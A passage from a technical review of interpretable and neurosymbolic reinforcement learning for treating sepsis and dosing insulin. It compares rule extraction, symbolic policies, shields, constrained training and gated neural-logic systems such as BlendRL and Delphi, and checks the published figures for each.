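The model has a layer of ANDs followed by a layer of ORs, with one OR for each action. A final function turns the outputs into action probabilities. Training starts with $\delta$ at a tenth of its full strength and raises it gradually, because otherwise the model may not learn any rules.

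Baugh and colleagues train the model with an actor-critic method. The logic model is the actor, which chooses actions. The critic is an ordinary neural network that estimates the future reward from each state. Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely when it turns out worse. The critic is not part of the finished policy, so nobody has to read it. Extra penalties during training push the nodes towards clear true or false outputs, so that the trained model is easier to turn into rules.

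This kind of training needs trial and error. The model can also learn by imitating an existing network, which would suit hospital records better.

### What the conversion to crisp rules costs

After training, the weights are still awkward numbers such as 1.29 or 4.33. Baugh and colleagues turn them into a logic program in four steps:

1. Remove every connection that makes practically no difference. In tasks that involve chance, no action's probability may move by more than 0.001.
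2. Set the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6, so that each condition counts fully or not at all. If the policy needs probabilities, do this only for the ANDs.
3. Remove any connections that are now unnecessary.
4. Write each node as a rule.

They tested the method on four kinds of task, none of them clinical: corridors in which some cells reverse left and right, the card game blackjack, a simulated taxi, and a corridor with doors. The table gives the average reward, where higher is better.

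| Task | Ordinary network | Soft logic | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, position known (4 cells) | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Corridor of 4 cells, only walls visible | −9.34 | −9.34 | −9.61 |
| Corridor of 5 cells, only walls visible | −14.30 | −14.21 | −15.36 |
| Corridor of 11 cells, only walls visible | −17.63 | −17.43 | −17.36 |
| Blackjack | −0.057 | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.55 | 7.42 | 7.60 |
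| Corridor with doors | −8.00 | −8.00 | −8.00 |

By design, removing connections causes almost no loss, and writing out the rules is exact or nearly so. The losses come from rounding the weights. In blackjack, rounding lowered the win rate from 42.2 to 40.8 percent, and the preferred move differed from a standard strategy in 28 percent of states, up from 20 percent. The taxi's average doesn't show occasional failures. From about 3 of the 300 possible starting positions, the converted models never completed the trip, even when they always took their preferred action.

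Rounding caused one failure in the door corridor. An action had three alternative reasons, with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. In one situation, only the reason weighted 0.76 held, and that weight was too low to trigger the action. After rounding, all three had a weight of 6, so any one of them was enough, and the program recommended two different actions at once. In a dosing system, that would mean two different doses for the same patient. Such failures were rare here. Of 32 training runs, 26 learned to finish the corridor, and 25 of those became working programs.

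With clinical measurements, rounding could also change the treatment of patients who are near a threshold. These tests largely avoid that problem because their inputs were either plainly true or false or had been pushed that way in training. A patient with a MAP of 64 and a lactate of 2.6, for example, only just meets both conditions. With the soft thresholds that Tao and colleagues use, her two inputs are about 0.10 and 0.02, and the AND node with weights of 6 gives almost −1, or false. Under a crisp rule, both conditions are true and she gets the drug.

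Accepting these drawbacks gives people a policy they can edit. Baugh and colleagues changed the door task so that the program had to operate the goal like a door instead of walking onto it. An ordinary network trained on the old task failed the new one. After they rewrote a few rules by hand and loaded them back into the neural model, it completed the new task in the fewest possible steps without retraining. A hospital could make similar edits when a guideline changes, but it would have to test them without a simulator as reliable as a toy corridor.

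Some results weaken the case for replacing networks with rules. Baugh and colleagues could not find settings that let the logic model learn the taxi task by itself, so they first trained an ordinary network and had the logic model imitate it. The rules can also become unreadable. One blackjack program had 37 rules defining intermediate conditions and 201 more assigning probabilities to the two moves, many with over 30 conditions, even though the player sees only the total of the hand, one of the dealer's cards, and whether there is a usable ace. In the door corridor, an additional network invented the predicates, so someone also had to work out what they meant.

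### Why readable rules are hard to learn

Graf and Emami (2024), in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, met the same difficulty when they tried to control the heating and cooling of simulated buildings. They sum it up as "the more learnable, the less interpretable". Their trees ask soft questions. At each question, the probability of taking a given branch is

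$$\sigma\big(\gamma\,(w \cdot x - c)\big)$$

where $w \cdot x$ is a weighted mix of all the inputs, $c$ is a threshold and $\gamma$ sets how sharp the threshold is. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the question whether MAP is below 65 is as soft as Tao and colleagues' predicate for low pressure, and training can adjust it. With $\gamma = 10$, a MAP of 64 gives nearly 1 and a MAP of 66 nearly 0. A doctor can read that as a plain threshold, but gradient descent has almost nothing to work with. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it estimates the effect of each change from a limited, noisy sample.

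In their test, electricity cost ten times as much between noon and 6 pm. A hand-written rule cooled the house beforehand, switched the cooling off while power was expensive, and otherwise kept the house at 20 °C. Overall, it beat both the soft trees and an ordinary network, but it did badly in cool months, when cooling beforehand was pointless. Trees that started from this rule usually stayed close enough to it for rounding to give readable rules again, while trees with random starting values did not. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to start from clinical guidelines, but it also means that much of the readability came from the person who wrote the first rule.

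Graf and Emami had more success with logical neural networks, which learn the meaning of AND and OR in a rule template. Given the template "IF hot AND fake THEN turn on the cooling", where "fake" was random noise, the network learned to ignore the noise. Its weights nearly always ended at 0 or 1. In one version, they started with smooth thresholds and gradually sharpened them. However, these were tiny problems in which a crisp rule was the best policy, and this was clear from the data. Hospital records are noisy and incomplete, and Graf and Emami consider it far from settled whether the same would happen with such data.

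Another option is to search for crisp rules directly. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, keep a neural critic but use a rule ensemble as the actor. They tested it in seven environments, again none of them clinical, and it matched or exceeded representative methods, including neural ones. A summary of the study on the website PaperNotes gives the score of each action $a$ in state $s$ as

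$$f_a(s) = \sum_j w_{a,j}\, q_{a,j}(s)$$

where $q_{a,j}$ is 1 if all the conditions of rule $j$ hold and 0 otherwise. Actions with higher scores are more likely.

Each rule is easy to read, but no single rule decides the action. According to PaperNotes, 12 rules per action worked best in the pole-balancing task. Using 12 for each of the 25 sepsis actions would make 300 rules. A doctor who asked why the patient got a medium dose would have to add up the weights for that dose and compare the total with 24 others. That explanation would be faithful to the policy, but it would hardly be a reason in the ordinary sense.

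### A readable policy for simulated sepsis

*Learning sparse symbolic policies for sepsis treatment* (Pettit, Petersen and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest figures on how much less effective treatment is under a readable policy. The study used a simulator of the immune response at the lining of the blood vessels, in which patients receive no fluids or vasopressors. Every 12 simulated hours, the policy sets a number between −1 and 1 for each of 11 cytokines, the small molecules that immune cells use as signals. A positive number strengthens the cytokine's effect and a negative one inhibits it. The drugs that would do this are hypothetical.

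The policies were tested on 100 kinds of patient, with three runs for each. Without treatment, 55.7 percent died. Pettit and colleagues then worked in four steps:

1. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units to set all 11 numbers. Mortality was 10.3 percent.
2. They fixed actions permanently at +1 or −1 wherever this reduced performance by less than 5 percent. Mortality rose to 37.0 percent.
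3. They searched for short formulas to replace the network for the actions that could still vary. The resulting "dense symbolic" policy had a mortality of 33.0 percent.
4. They set as many actions as possible to zero, again allowing a loss of up to 5 percent each time. Mortality under this "sparse symbolic" policy was 29.0 percent.

Pettit and colleagues present the rise in mortality from 10.3 to 29.0 percent as a tradeoff for simplicity and readability. In their own figures, the whole increase came in the second step, while a neural network was still choosing the actions that varied. If the percentages cover all 300 runs, deaths rose from 31 to 111 in that step. Mortality did not rise when formulas replaced the network, and the later falls of 4 percentage points each are small enough to be due to chance.

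The 5 percent limit did not prevent this, perhaps because small losses accumulated. Seven losses of 5 percent in a row would reduce survival from 90 to about 63 percent, which matches the observed drop. The network's training on only one kind of patient may also have contributed, since an action that could safely stay fixed for that kind may have needed to vary for others.

The formulas only had to replace what was left of a policy that had already lost most of its advantage, so we can't conclude that using formulas doesn't reduce performance. Testing whether readable formulas can match the full network would require searching for formulas for all 11 actions without fixing any first. Until then, even Rudin's proposed law would allow the network in this simulator, because about 19 more patients in every 100 died under the readable policy.

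In the final policy, six actions are zero and three are constant: it always strengthens PAF and sIL1r and always inhibits IL10. Only two actions respond to the patient:

$$a_{\text{TNF}} = \sin(\text{IL8}) - \sin(\text{sIL1r})$$

$$a_{\text{IL8}} = \cos(\text{IL8} - \text{IL1})$$

These formulas are short, and they are completely faithful explanations because they are the policy. Yet no doctor would accept "because of the sine of IL8" as a reason. Nothing in the patient's body follows a sine wave. The sine appears because the search could use arithmetic, sines, cosines, exponentials and logarithms, but not comparisons such as "IL8 is high". Pettit and colleagues note that the values never vary enough for the waves to matter, and that a simple quadratic works as well as the cosine.

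The formulas make more sense in words. A small number is almost equal to its sine, so the first formula means roughly "strengthen TNF when IL8 is higher than sIL1r". Pettit and colleagues don't explain why that should help, but they do interpret the second formula. IL8 draws immune cells to damaged tissue and IL1 spreads inflammation, so a growing gap between them suggests that inflammation is getting out of control, and the policy responds by reducing IL8. But over the range of gaps they describe, from 0 to about 0.5, the cosine falls only from 1 to 0.88, so in practice the policy strengthens IL8 heavily whatever the gap. A doctor might find "always strengthen IL8" more informative than the formula, and could then ask whether it is a good idea.

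The policy constantly inhibits IL10, which raises a similar question. IL10 limits inflammation, and this version of the simulator represents patients whose immune response is too weak, so inhibiting IL10 makes sense. The same rule could harm a patient with too much inflammation, and the policy contains no condition to distinguish between these two kinds of patient.

### Trees that take the patient's history into account

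The sepsis policies described so far ignore how a patient reached her current state. *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) builds decision trees that change with the patient's history. Like Matsson and colleagues' trees, these trees learn from records alone. They imitate clinicians instead of maximising a reward, so they describe existing practice, good or bad.

Its trees use soft questions like those of Graf and Emami. The inputs are the latest measurements and a list of numbers that summarises the patient's past. Each end point of the tree gives the probability of each action, a new summary, and a prediction of the next measurements. The new summary shifts the thresholds at the next time step. In the tree for antibiotics, for instance, the temperature threshold depends on whether earlier data suggested an infection. The tree grows during training, and a new question stays only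 if it helps the tree imitate clinicians better on cases held back from training.

Pace and colleagues tested the method on two sets of records. For 1,625 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, the model predicted whether doctors would order an MRI scan. For 4,222 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, it predicted antibiotic prescriptions from eight measurements. The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a case in which doctors acted than to one in which they didn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how well five practising UK clinicians thought they could understand each model, on a scale of 0 to 10.

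| Model | MRI scans | Antibiotics | Clinicians' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree without history | 0.53 | 0.50 | 9.3 |
| POETREE | 0.62 | 0.68 | 8.3 |
| Decision boundaries between estimated disease states | 0.44 | 0.65 | 7.3 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.3 |

POETREE imitated the doctors about as well as the neural network and was far easier to understand. The five clinicians who scored the methods did not know which one Pace and colleagues had developed, which makes the scores more credible, but five is a very small sample and they saw only the Alzheimer's example. They said the tree resembled their own way of eliminating possibilities. They found the summary of the patient's past much harder to interpret, understandably, since in the best version it was eight unnamed numbers. The tree without history got the highest score for clarity, although it predicted hardly anything.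 Even POETREE's 0.62 and 0.68 leave much of the doctors' behaviour unexplained.

The trees that the clinicians saw were also simpler than the trained ones. Each question in a trained tree combines all the measurements, so Pace and colleagues kept only the measurement with the largest weight and compared it with a single threshold. This reduced agreement with the doctors from 79.9 to 75.9 percent on antibiotics and from 77.6 to 74.7 percent on MRI scans. Adjusting the thresholds with the model's predictions of the other measurements raised agreement only slightly, to 76.0 and 75.4 percent.

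If a hospital used the soft tree for decisions and showed doctors the simple one, it would again have two models, which would disagree on at least 4 percent of antibiotic decisions. Using the simple tree for both would remove the discrepancy but lower accuracy.

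## The view that clinical rules and a network should decide together

Some researchers use the network and the rules together to choose each dose. They hope to avoid the loss of performance that Pettit and colleagues saw after simplifying a simulated sepsis policy. They also want the rules to affect treatment, which a surrogate's rules never do.

The main argument for this view is that guidelines and hospital records contain different knowledge. If doctors nearly always gave a vasopressor when mean arterial pressure fell below 50, the network's Q-value for withholding the drug would be a guess. A guideline panel can draw on trials, physiology and experience from other hospitals. Its advice also stays the same when the records misleadingly link high doses with death.

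Guidelines also leave some questions open, such as how much fluid to give after the first few litres. A network can suggest an amount by comparing the patient with thousands of similar ones.

Tao and colleagues also argue that conservative Q-learning discourages rare treatments whether they help or kill patients, while rules can exclude just the dangerous ones. This is an advantage, but a rule that permits an unusual dose provides no evidence that the dose is good.

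A hospital could also give the guideline to a large language model and ask it for a dose. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), a study of guideline-based treatment planning, found that ordinary code follows guideline rules more reliably than language models do. Even with the same patient data, the models sometimes took a path that the guideline doesn't allow, which supports keeping the guideline as explicit rules. The study proposes a system in which a language model reads the patient's notes, code applies the rules, and the language model writes up the result.

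When clinical rules and a network decide together, the explanation for a decision can include both, for example a rule about low blood pressure and a high Q-value for the same dose. How useful that explanation is depends on how the system combines the two, and there are four main ways to do this.

| Method | What the rules change | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | the chosen action, if a rule forbids it | a sepsis benchmark based on hospital records; a diabetes simulator |
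| Cost or loss term | the network's training | sepsis records; simple games |
| Bias | the action probabilities or Q-values | simple games only |
| Gate | the weight of the rules in each decision | sepsis records; a diabetes simulator; Atari games |

### A shield that replaces forbidden actions

A shield is a rule-based filter that replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. If $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions that the rules permit in state $s$, the simplest version chooses

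$$a = \underset{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}{\arg\max}\; Q(s,a')$$

A rule might forbid withholding vasopressors if a patient's MAP is still below 65 after the initial fluid. For the patient with a MAP of 55, this rule removes the five actions without a vasopressor, and the shield picks the best of the other 20. If the network had chosen one of the removed actions, the doctor can see which dose the shield rejected and which rule was responsible. Otherwise, the doctor learns only that no rule forbids the dose.

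Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested a shield on ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark derived from MIMIC-III. They wrote four constraints based on the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. They first trained a policy with penalties for breaking the constraints, and its violation rate was 22.88 percent, the lowest of the methods they compared. Adding the shield reduced the rate to 0.41 percent, so penalties during training were a poor substitute for checking each action.

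The shield changed about 21 percent of the policy's decisions and provided no explanation for the other 79 percent. A shield that changes this many decisions also needs very good rules, but many sepsis recommendations are only conditional. In addition, the network's Q-values assume that the same policy will choose all the later actions. If the shield replaces a fifth of those actions, the Q-values describe a course of treatment that the patient won't get.

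Insulin dosing shows what can go wrong when rules depend only on the patient's current state. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a diabetes simulator in which a policy recommends insulin and meals. One of their shields applied fixed thresholds for glucose and for insulin still active in the body, and it often made glucose control worse than having no shield. Each rule was sensible, but together they caused large swings in glucose. The shield corrected high glucose with large doses of insulin, which lowered it too far, and then recommended food, which raised it again.

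Their other shield uses a neural network to forecast the patient's glucose after each likely action. It then adjusts the policy's probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a \mid s) = \text{softmax}\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + M(s,a)\big)$$

The softmax function rescales the results so that they add up to 1. $M$ is negative for actions with a dangerous forecast. A value of −3, for instance, cuts an action's odds to about a twentieth, so the shield discourages such actions without quite forbidding them. It operates in three ranges:

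1. Below 60 mg/dL, it recommends sugar and blocks insulin, whatever the forecast.
2. From 60 to 80, it leaves the policy alone, because small errors in the forecast had led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.
3. At 80 or above, it penalises actions if the forecast falls below 80 or rises too high.

The clinical limit for low glucose is 70, so the threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the probability that the forecast is no more than 10 too high is, say, 95 percent, a permitted action keeps glucose at 70 or above with at least that probability. The proof doesn't establish how often the forecast is that accurate, and a forecast can fail after a meal that the patient didn't announce.

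Each policy was trained on one simulated patient and tested on others. In type 2 diabetes, the forecasting shield raised one policy's time in the target glucose range from 81.5 to 95.1 percent. When the underlying policy was very poor, the fixed rules sometimes worked better, because the forecasting shield could only adjust the policy's own suggestions. The forecasting shield can also give a more useful reason, such as "this dose would take your glucose to 65 within two hours". But that reason comes from a second neural network, which the patient can't check any more easily than the first.

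### A cost or loss term in training

Instead of correcting a finished policy, one can make the network learn under the rules. It can then plan around them, which a policy with a shield added afterwards can't do. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, did this for sepsis with a method called OGSRL. It searches for the policy that solves

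$$\max_{\pi} V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c_j}(\pi) \le \bar{c}_j \ \text{ for each } j, \qquad V_g(\pi) \le \bar{c}_g$$

$V_r$ is the expected total reward, where the reward at each step is 1 divided by the SOFA score. Each $V_{c_j}$ is the expected total cost of breaking clinical limit $j$, and $\bar{c}_j$ is the maximum allowed. The two limits are that oxygen saturation should be at least 92 percent and urine output at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour, which is 35 mL an hour for someone who weighs 70 kg.

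$V_g$ measures how often the policy leads to combinations of patient state and dose that the records don't cover. A component that Yan and colleagues call the guardian detects these combinations. Conservative Q-learning discourages unfamiliar doses, but a series of familiar doses can still bring a patient into an unfamiliar state. The guardian detects both unfamiliar doses and unfamiliar states.

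A model built from 18,923 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III predicts a patient's next state from similar recorded cases. The policy was trained inside this model, and the results show how much each part contributed.

| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical limits only | almost 0% | not available |
| Guardian only | 57.1% | 2.3% |
| Clinical limits and guardian | 54.9% | 1.4% |
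| Doctors' recorded treatment | – | 6.3% |

With the clinical limits alone, the policy moved so far from recorded practice that it was useless. Most of the reduction in estimated mortality came from the guardian, which contains no medical rules. Adding the clinical limits lowered estimated mortality by another 0.9 percentage points, about twice the standard deviation between training runs. These are estimates from records, and nobody has treated patients with the policy.

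The limits apply to averages over patients, so a policy can satisfy the urine limit and still leave one patient producing far too little urine. They also don't explain individual doses. A doctor could learn that the policy was trained to protect urine output, but not whether this affected her patient's dose. To find out, someone would have to train a second policy without the limit and compare the two. The guardian is more useful here, since it could warn her that the records contain few patients like hers.

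Yan and colleagues prefer setting limits during training to using shields, partly because they consider real-time corrections infeasible in medicine. That claim seems too strong for a system that only advises, since software can easily replace a recommendation before the doctor sees it. Their better argument is that a policy trained under the limits takes them into account from the start. Zhang and Mi's results suggest using both training limits and shields.

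The rules can also recommend actions during training instead of setting limits. Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, start from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that restricts how far each update can change the policy. They turn the rules into a reference policy:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) = \frac{w(a,s)}{\sum_{a'} w(a',s)}, \qquad w(a,s) = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if the rules suggest } a \\ 1-\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

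$\eta$ represents confidence in the rules, but even a high value favors the suggested action only fairly weakly when there are many actions. With the 25 sepsis actions, a confidence of 0.9 and one suggested action, the weights are 0.9 for that action and 0.1 for each of the other 24. Dividing by their sum of 3.3 gives the suggested action a probability of 27 percent and each of the others 3 percent.

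Training then minimises the usual PPO loss minus a symbolic term:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} - \Theta\, L_{\text{sym}}, \qquad L_{\text{sym}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big)\Big], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

$A$ is the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic estimated. The clip function keeps $\rho$ between 0.8 and 1.2. When an action turns out well, the symbolic term makes it more likely, but only until its probability is 1.2 times the reference. This limit is about 33 percent for the suggested action and under 4 percent for any other. The rules determine how far the symbolic term can move an action's probability, while experience determines whether it moves up or down. Setting $\eta$ to 1 would give every action except the suggested one a reference probability of zero, which Murari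 and colleagues say would amount to shielding.

The experiments used only small games. In one, where a character delivers coffee and mail around an office, the symbolic term led to the best final results on the harder tasks. In another, where a ball has to touch coloured balls in a set order, training with the term did worse than plain PPO on a harder task, perhaps because it restricted exploration too early. In the main experiments, $\Theta$ falls to zero during training. The finished policy is then an ordinary network trained with the help of rules, so the rules can't be given as its reasons for a dose, though one could still measure how often it agrees with them.

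### A bias on probabilities or Q-values

Murari and colleagues also tried adding a bias to the network's output. They multiplied the probability of each action the rules suggested by $1 + \lambda\varepsilon$, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. $\lambda$ is confidence in the rules, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks during training. The factor is at most 2. At that maximum, if the network gives a medium vasopressor dose a probability of 30 percent and the rules suggest only that dose, the probability rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or 46 percent. The bias helped the program find good strategies early on, and it clearly beat the symbolic loss in the largest games.

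For networks that produce Q-values, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a)\,(1 + \varepsilon\, w_a)$$

where $w_a$ is $\rho$ if the rules suggest the action and $1-\rho$ if they don't. In this formula, $\rho$ is confidence in the rules. The factor $\varepsilon$ is the share of actions that the program chooses by exploring. It starts high and falls during training. In one of their games, it stopped at 0.3, with $\rho$ at 0.8, so suggested actions had their Q-values multiplied by 1.24 and others by 1.06.

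This could give an unusually clear explanation of a sepsis recommendation. Suppose the network gives a high vasopressor dose a Q-value of 44 on the AI Clinician's scale and a medium dose 40, but a rule suggests the medium dose. The adjusted values are 46.6 for the high dose and 49.6 for the medium, so the system recommends the medium dose. A doctor could see that the network rated the high dose slightly higher, that a rule changed the result, and by how much.

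The formula would need a correction first, because it assumes that Q-values are positive. In these games the reward is never negative, but the AI Clinician's reward for a death is −100. For a patient with roughly a 30 percent chance of survival, the values might be −44 for the high dose and −40 for the medium one. Multiplication gives −46.6 and −49.6, so the system recommends the high dose, which has the lower value in the network and no support from the rules. For the sickest patients, the rules would therefore count against the treatments they support. Adding 100 to every Q-value beforehand would solve this, but it would also increase the rules' influence for patients who are doing well. At a shifted value near 200, a rule could override a difference of up to 29 points, or about 14 percentage points of survival.

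Veronese and colleagues took rules that other researchers had learned in small versions of the games and used them in larger ones. In a game where the player must find the right key for a door, their method earned more than twice the reward of an ordinary network when there were several keys. The rules were too weak to help much when the confidence assigned to them was 0.5 or less, and the method relied too heavily on imperfect rules when it was close to 1. Letting the rules' influence fade further also reduced performance, so it may be worth keeping some of it permanently.

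Much of this work aims to make trial and error more efficient, which doesn't help when a program learns only from hospital records. But Veronese and colleagues also tested adjusting Q-values without the rule-guided exploration, and this did almost as well as the full method. The adjustment could work with records, although neither group has tried it on clinical data.

### A gate that mixes two policies

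In a gated system, the rules form a policy of their own. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, combine a neural policy and a logic policy for Atari games as follows:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta\, \pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid s) + (1-\beta)\, \pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid s)$$

The gate sets $\beta$, a number from 0 to 1, separately for each state, and can itself consist of rules. In *Kangaroo*, a game where the player climbs ladders while monkeys attack, one rule (weight 0.78) favours the network when a monkey is close, and another (weight 0.11) favours the logic policy when nothing is nearby. The logic policy finds the way to the next ladder, and the network handles the fighting. A sepsis gate might similarly rely on the rules for patients whom the guideline clearly covers and on the network for those with unusual combinations of illnesses.

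The language model GPT-4o wrote the rules, and training adjusted their weights. Shindo and colleagues deliberately didn't tell GPT-4o that the player could punch the monkeys in *Kangaroo*, to see whether the network would make up for missing rules, and it did. On a scale where a human player scores 100, the combined system scored 474 in that game, compared with 150 for the best alternative. It also outscored the alternatives in the two other games they tried, but scored below the human level in both. A gate made of rules worked better than a neural one in the two games where they compared them.

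The explanation consists of the value of $\beta$, the rules that contributed most, and a map of the pixels that most influenced the network. For sepsis, a list of influential measurements would replace the map. The doctor gets real reasons when $\beta$ is near 0, but little more than the list when it is near 1, which may happen most often in difficult cases.

One detail of the training matters for anyone who wants to copy it in medicine. To stop the system from ignoring one of its halves, Shindo and colleagues add a term that is largest when $\beta$ is 0.5 and zero when $\beta$ is 0 or 1:

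$$R = -\beta \log \beta - (1-\beta)\log(1-\beta)$$

The system therefore receives extra reward for using the rules, whether or not they improve its play. In a hospital, a recommendation might cite a guideline partly because training rewarded the use of guidelines.

A gate can also depend on how sure the network is. Lops, Ramdan and colleagues, in *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, combine a network with a small language model that gives guideline-style advice on insulin. They measure the network's uncertainty by the spread $\sigma$ of its action probabilities, and set the insulin rate to

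$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{net}} & \text{if } \sigma \le 0.01 \text{ and the two rates differ by less than } 0.01 \\ 0.4\,a_{\text{net}} + 0.6\,a_{\text{adv}} & \text{if } \sigma \ge 0.05 \\ 0.5\,a_{\text{net}} + 0.5\,a_{\text{adv}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a_{\text{adv}}$ is the advisor's rate. Lops and colleagues describe this as relying mainly on the network when it is confident. In fact, the network has sole control only if the advisor also practically agrees with it. If it is confident and the advisor disagrees, each gets half the weight.

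Lops and colleagues trained the advisor, a language model, on artificial examples in which the insulin dose was 0.05 × (glucose − 100) plus random noise, and never below zero. At a glucose level of 145, the formula gives 2.25 units before noise, or 0.15 units a minute over 15 minutes. A patient could read this formula in a few seconds, so the language model mainly makes the rule harder to understand.

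If the network's rate is 0.05 and its spread is 0.06, the gate gives 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11 units a minute. A separate set of safety rules then stops insulin when glucose is below 90 mg/dL and limits each change to 0.03 units a minute. If the previous rate was 0.05, the pump delivers 0.08. A full explanation of that rate would have to mention the network, the advisor and the limit on changes.

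Lops and colleagues tested the system on ten simulated adults. On average, it kept glucose in the target range 86.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the network and safety rules without the advisor. It also used 15 percent more insulin, which they acknowledge may account for part of the improvement. But one adult's time in range fell from 94 to 77 percent, and another's time with low glucose rose from 0.3 to 11.3 percent.

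BlendRL mixes probabilities and then chooses one action, whereas the insulin system averages the doses. Averaging is reasonable for a single drug, because the result lies between two doses that each have some support. It could be dangerous in sepsis, because if the rules favour a lot of fluid with little vasopressor and the network favours the opposite, the average is a moderate amount of both, which neither recommended.

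### How Delphi combines rules and a network

Delphi, the system by Tao and colleagues, is the fullest attempt to apply this view to sepsis. It uses 16,753 patient trajectories from MIMIC-III for training and 4,189 for testing.

Delphi first converts each measurement into a category such as low, normal or high, using thresholds based on guidelines. It groups the variables into eight body systems, including the heart and circulation, the lungs, the kidneys and blood clotting. Unlike the AI Clinician's 750 states, these categories have clinical names, but they discard information. If "low" means a MAP under 65, 40 and 64 fall into the same category.

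Next, Delphi links the variables in a causal graph, a set of arrows from causes to effects. Tao and colleagues define six subgroups of sepsis by which organ system is failing: the brain, lungs, clotting, liver, circulation or kidneys. They learn a separate graph for each with the Peter–Clark algorithm, which starts by linking all the variables and then removes the link between any two that are statistically independent after accounting for others. The standard version of this algorithm assumes that no unmeasured factor affects two of the variables. This is a bold assumption for hospital records, so the arrows are hypotheses about causes.

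At each time step, Delphi assigns the patient to one subgroup and adjusts that subgroup's graph to her condition:

$$E_t[i,j] = E^{(c)}[i,j] \cdot \alpha_{kl}(s_t)$$

$E^{(c)}[i,j]$ is 1 if subgroup $c$ has an arrow from variable $i$ to variable $j$, and 0 if not. The factor $\alpha_{kl}$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the patient's current state. All arrows from body system $k$ to body system $l$ share the same factor, so the eight body systems need only 64 factors, while the 48 variables allow 2,256 arrows. This makes the adjustment fairly coarse. For example, it can strengthen all the effects of the circulation on the kidneys, but not just one of them. Delphi then blends the new graph with the one from the previous step so that it doesn't change too abruptly. Choosing a single subgroup is also awkward, since patients with severe sepsis often have several failing organs.

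A graph neural network, which passes information along the arrows, turns the graph and the categories into a description of the patient. In each layer, a variable $i$ updates its list of numbers $h_i$ from those of its direct causes:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(W_1 h_i^{(l)} + W_2 \sum_{j \to i} h_j^{(l)} + b\Big) + \gamma\, h_i^{(0)}$$

Each layer has its own learned weights $W_1$, $W_2$, $b$ and $\gamma$, and the last term preserves the variable's original value. Tao and colleagues give an example in which low blood volume leads to low pressure, then to poor blood flow in the kidneys, and finally to high creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble. After three layers, the numbers for creatinine can reflect the low blood volume. The structure is easier to follow than a plain network's, but the numbers passed along the arrows still have no named meaning.

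### Delphi's rules and their weights

Delphi has two sets of rules. The first contains guideline rules that physicians supplied and Tao and colleagues wrote as Horn rules. They extracted the second from the behaviour of a deep Q-network they had trained beforehand, discarding candidate rules with a frequency below 0.03. When choosing which measurements to include in a rule, they gave priority to those with large gradients. The gradient $\partial Q(s,a)/\partial x_i$ shows how much the Q-value of an action changes when measurement $x_i$ changes slightly.

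The frequency cut-off removes flukes, but it also removes rules for rare situations. The network has the least data on those situations, so Delphi depends on the physicians' rules to cover them. The extracted rules also aren't an independent source of knowledge, because they carry over the earlier network's mistakes. The new network, trained on the same records, may well repeat those mistakes. The rules and the network would then be wrong in the same way, and a doctor might take their agreement as confirmation.

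For each rule $k$, Delphi calculates a support, which measures how strongly the rule favours its action for this patient:

$$S_k(s_t) = \omega_k \prod_{j} p_{k,j}(s_t)$$

Here $p_{k,j}$ is the soft truth value of condition $j$, and $\omega_k$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that changes during training. Tao and colleagues apply the rule that recommends a medium vasopressor dose to the patient with a MAP of 55 and a lactate of 3.8, using a weight of 0.8. The table compares their rounded figures with the exact ones.

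| Step | Rounded | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure is low: $\sigma((65-55)/5)$ | 0.9 | 0.881 |
| Lactate is high: $\sigma((3.8-2.5)/2)$ | 0.7 | 0.657 |
| Both conditions together | 0.63 | 0.579 |
| Support, with a rule weight of 0.8 | 0.504 | 0.463 |

Rounding so early makes the support about 9 percent too high. That hardly matters in an example, but it could change the dose if two actions were close.

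Because the conditions are multiplied together, each extra one can only lower the support, so detailed rules tend to have less influence than crude ones. Suppose a guideline rule adds a third condition, that the patient has already had enough fluid, and this is true to a degree of 0.8. The support falls from 0.463 to 0.370, although the rule now describes her situation better. Training can raise the rule's weight to compensate, but never above 1.

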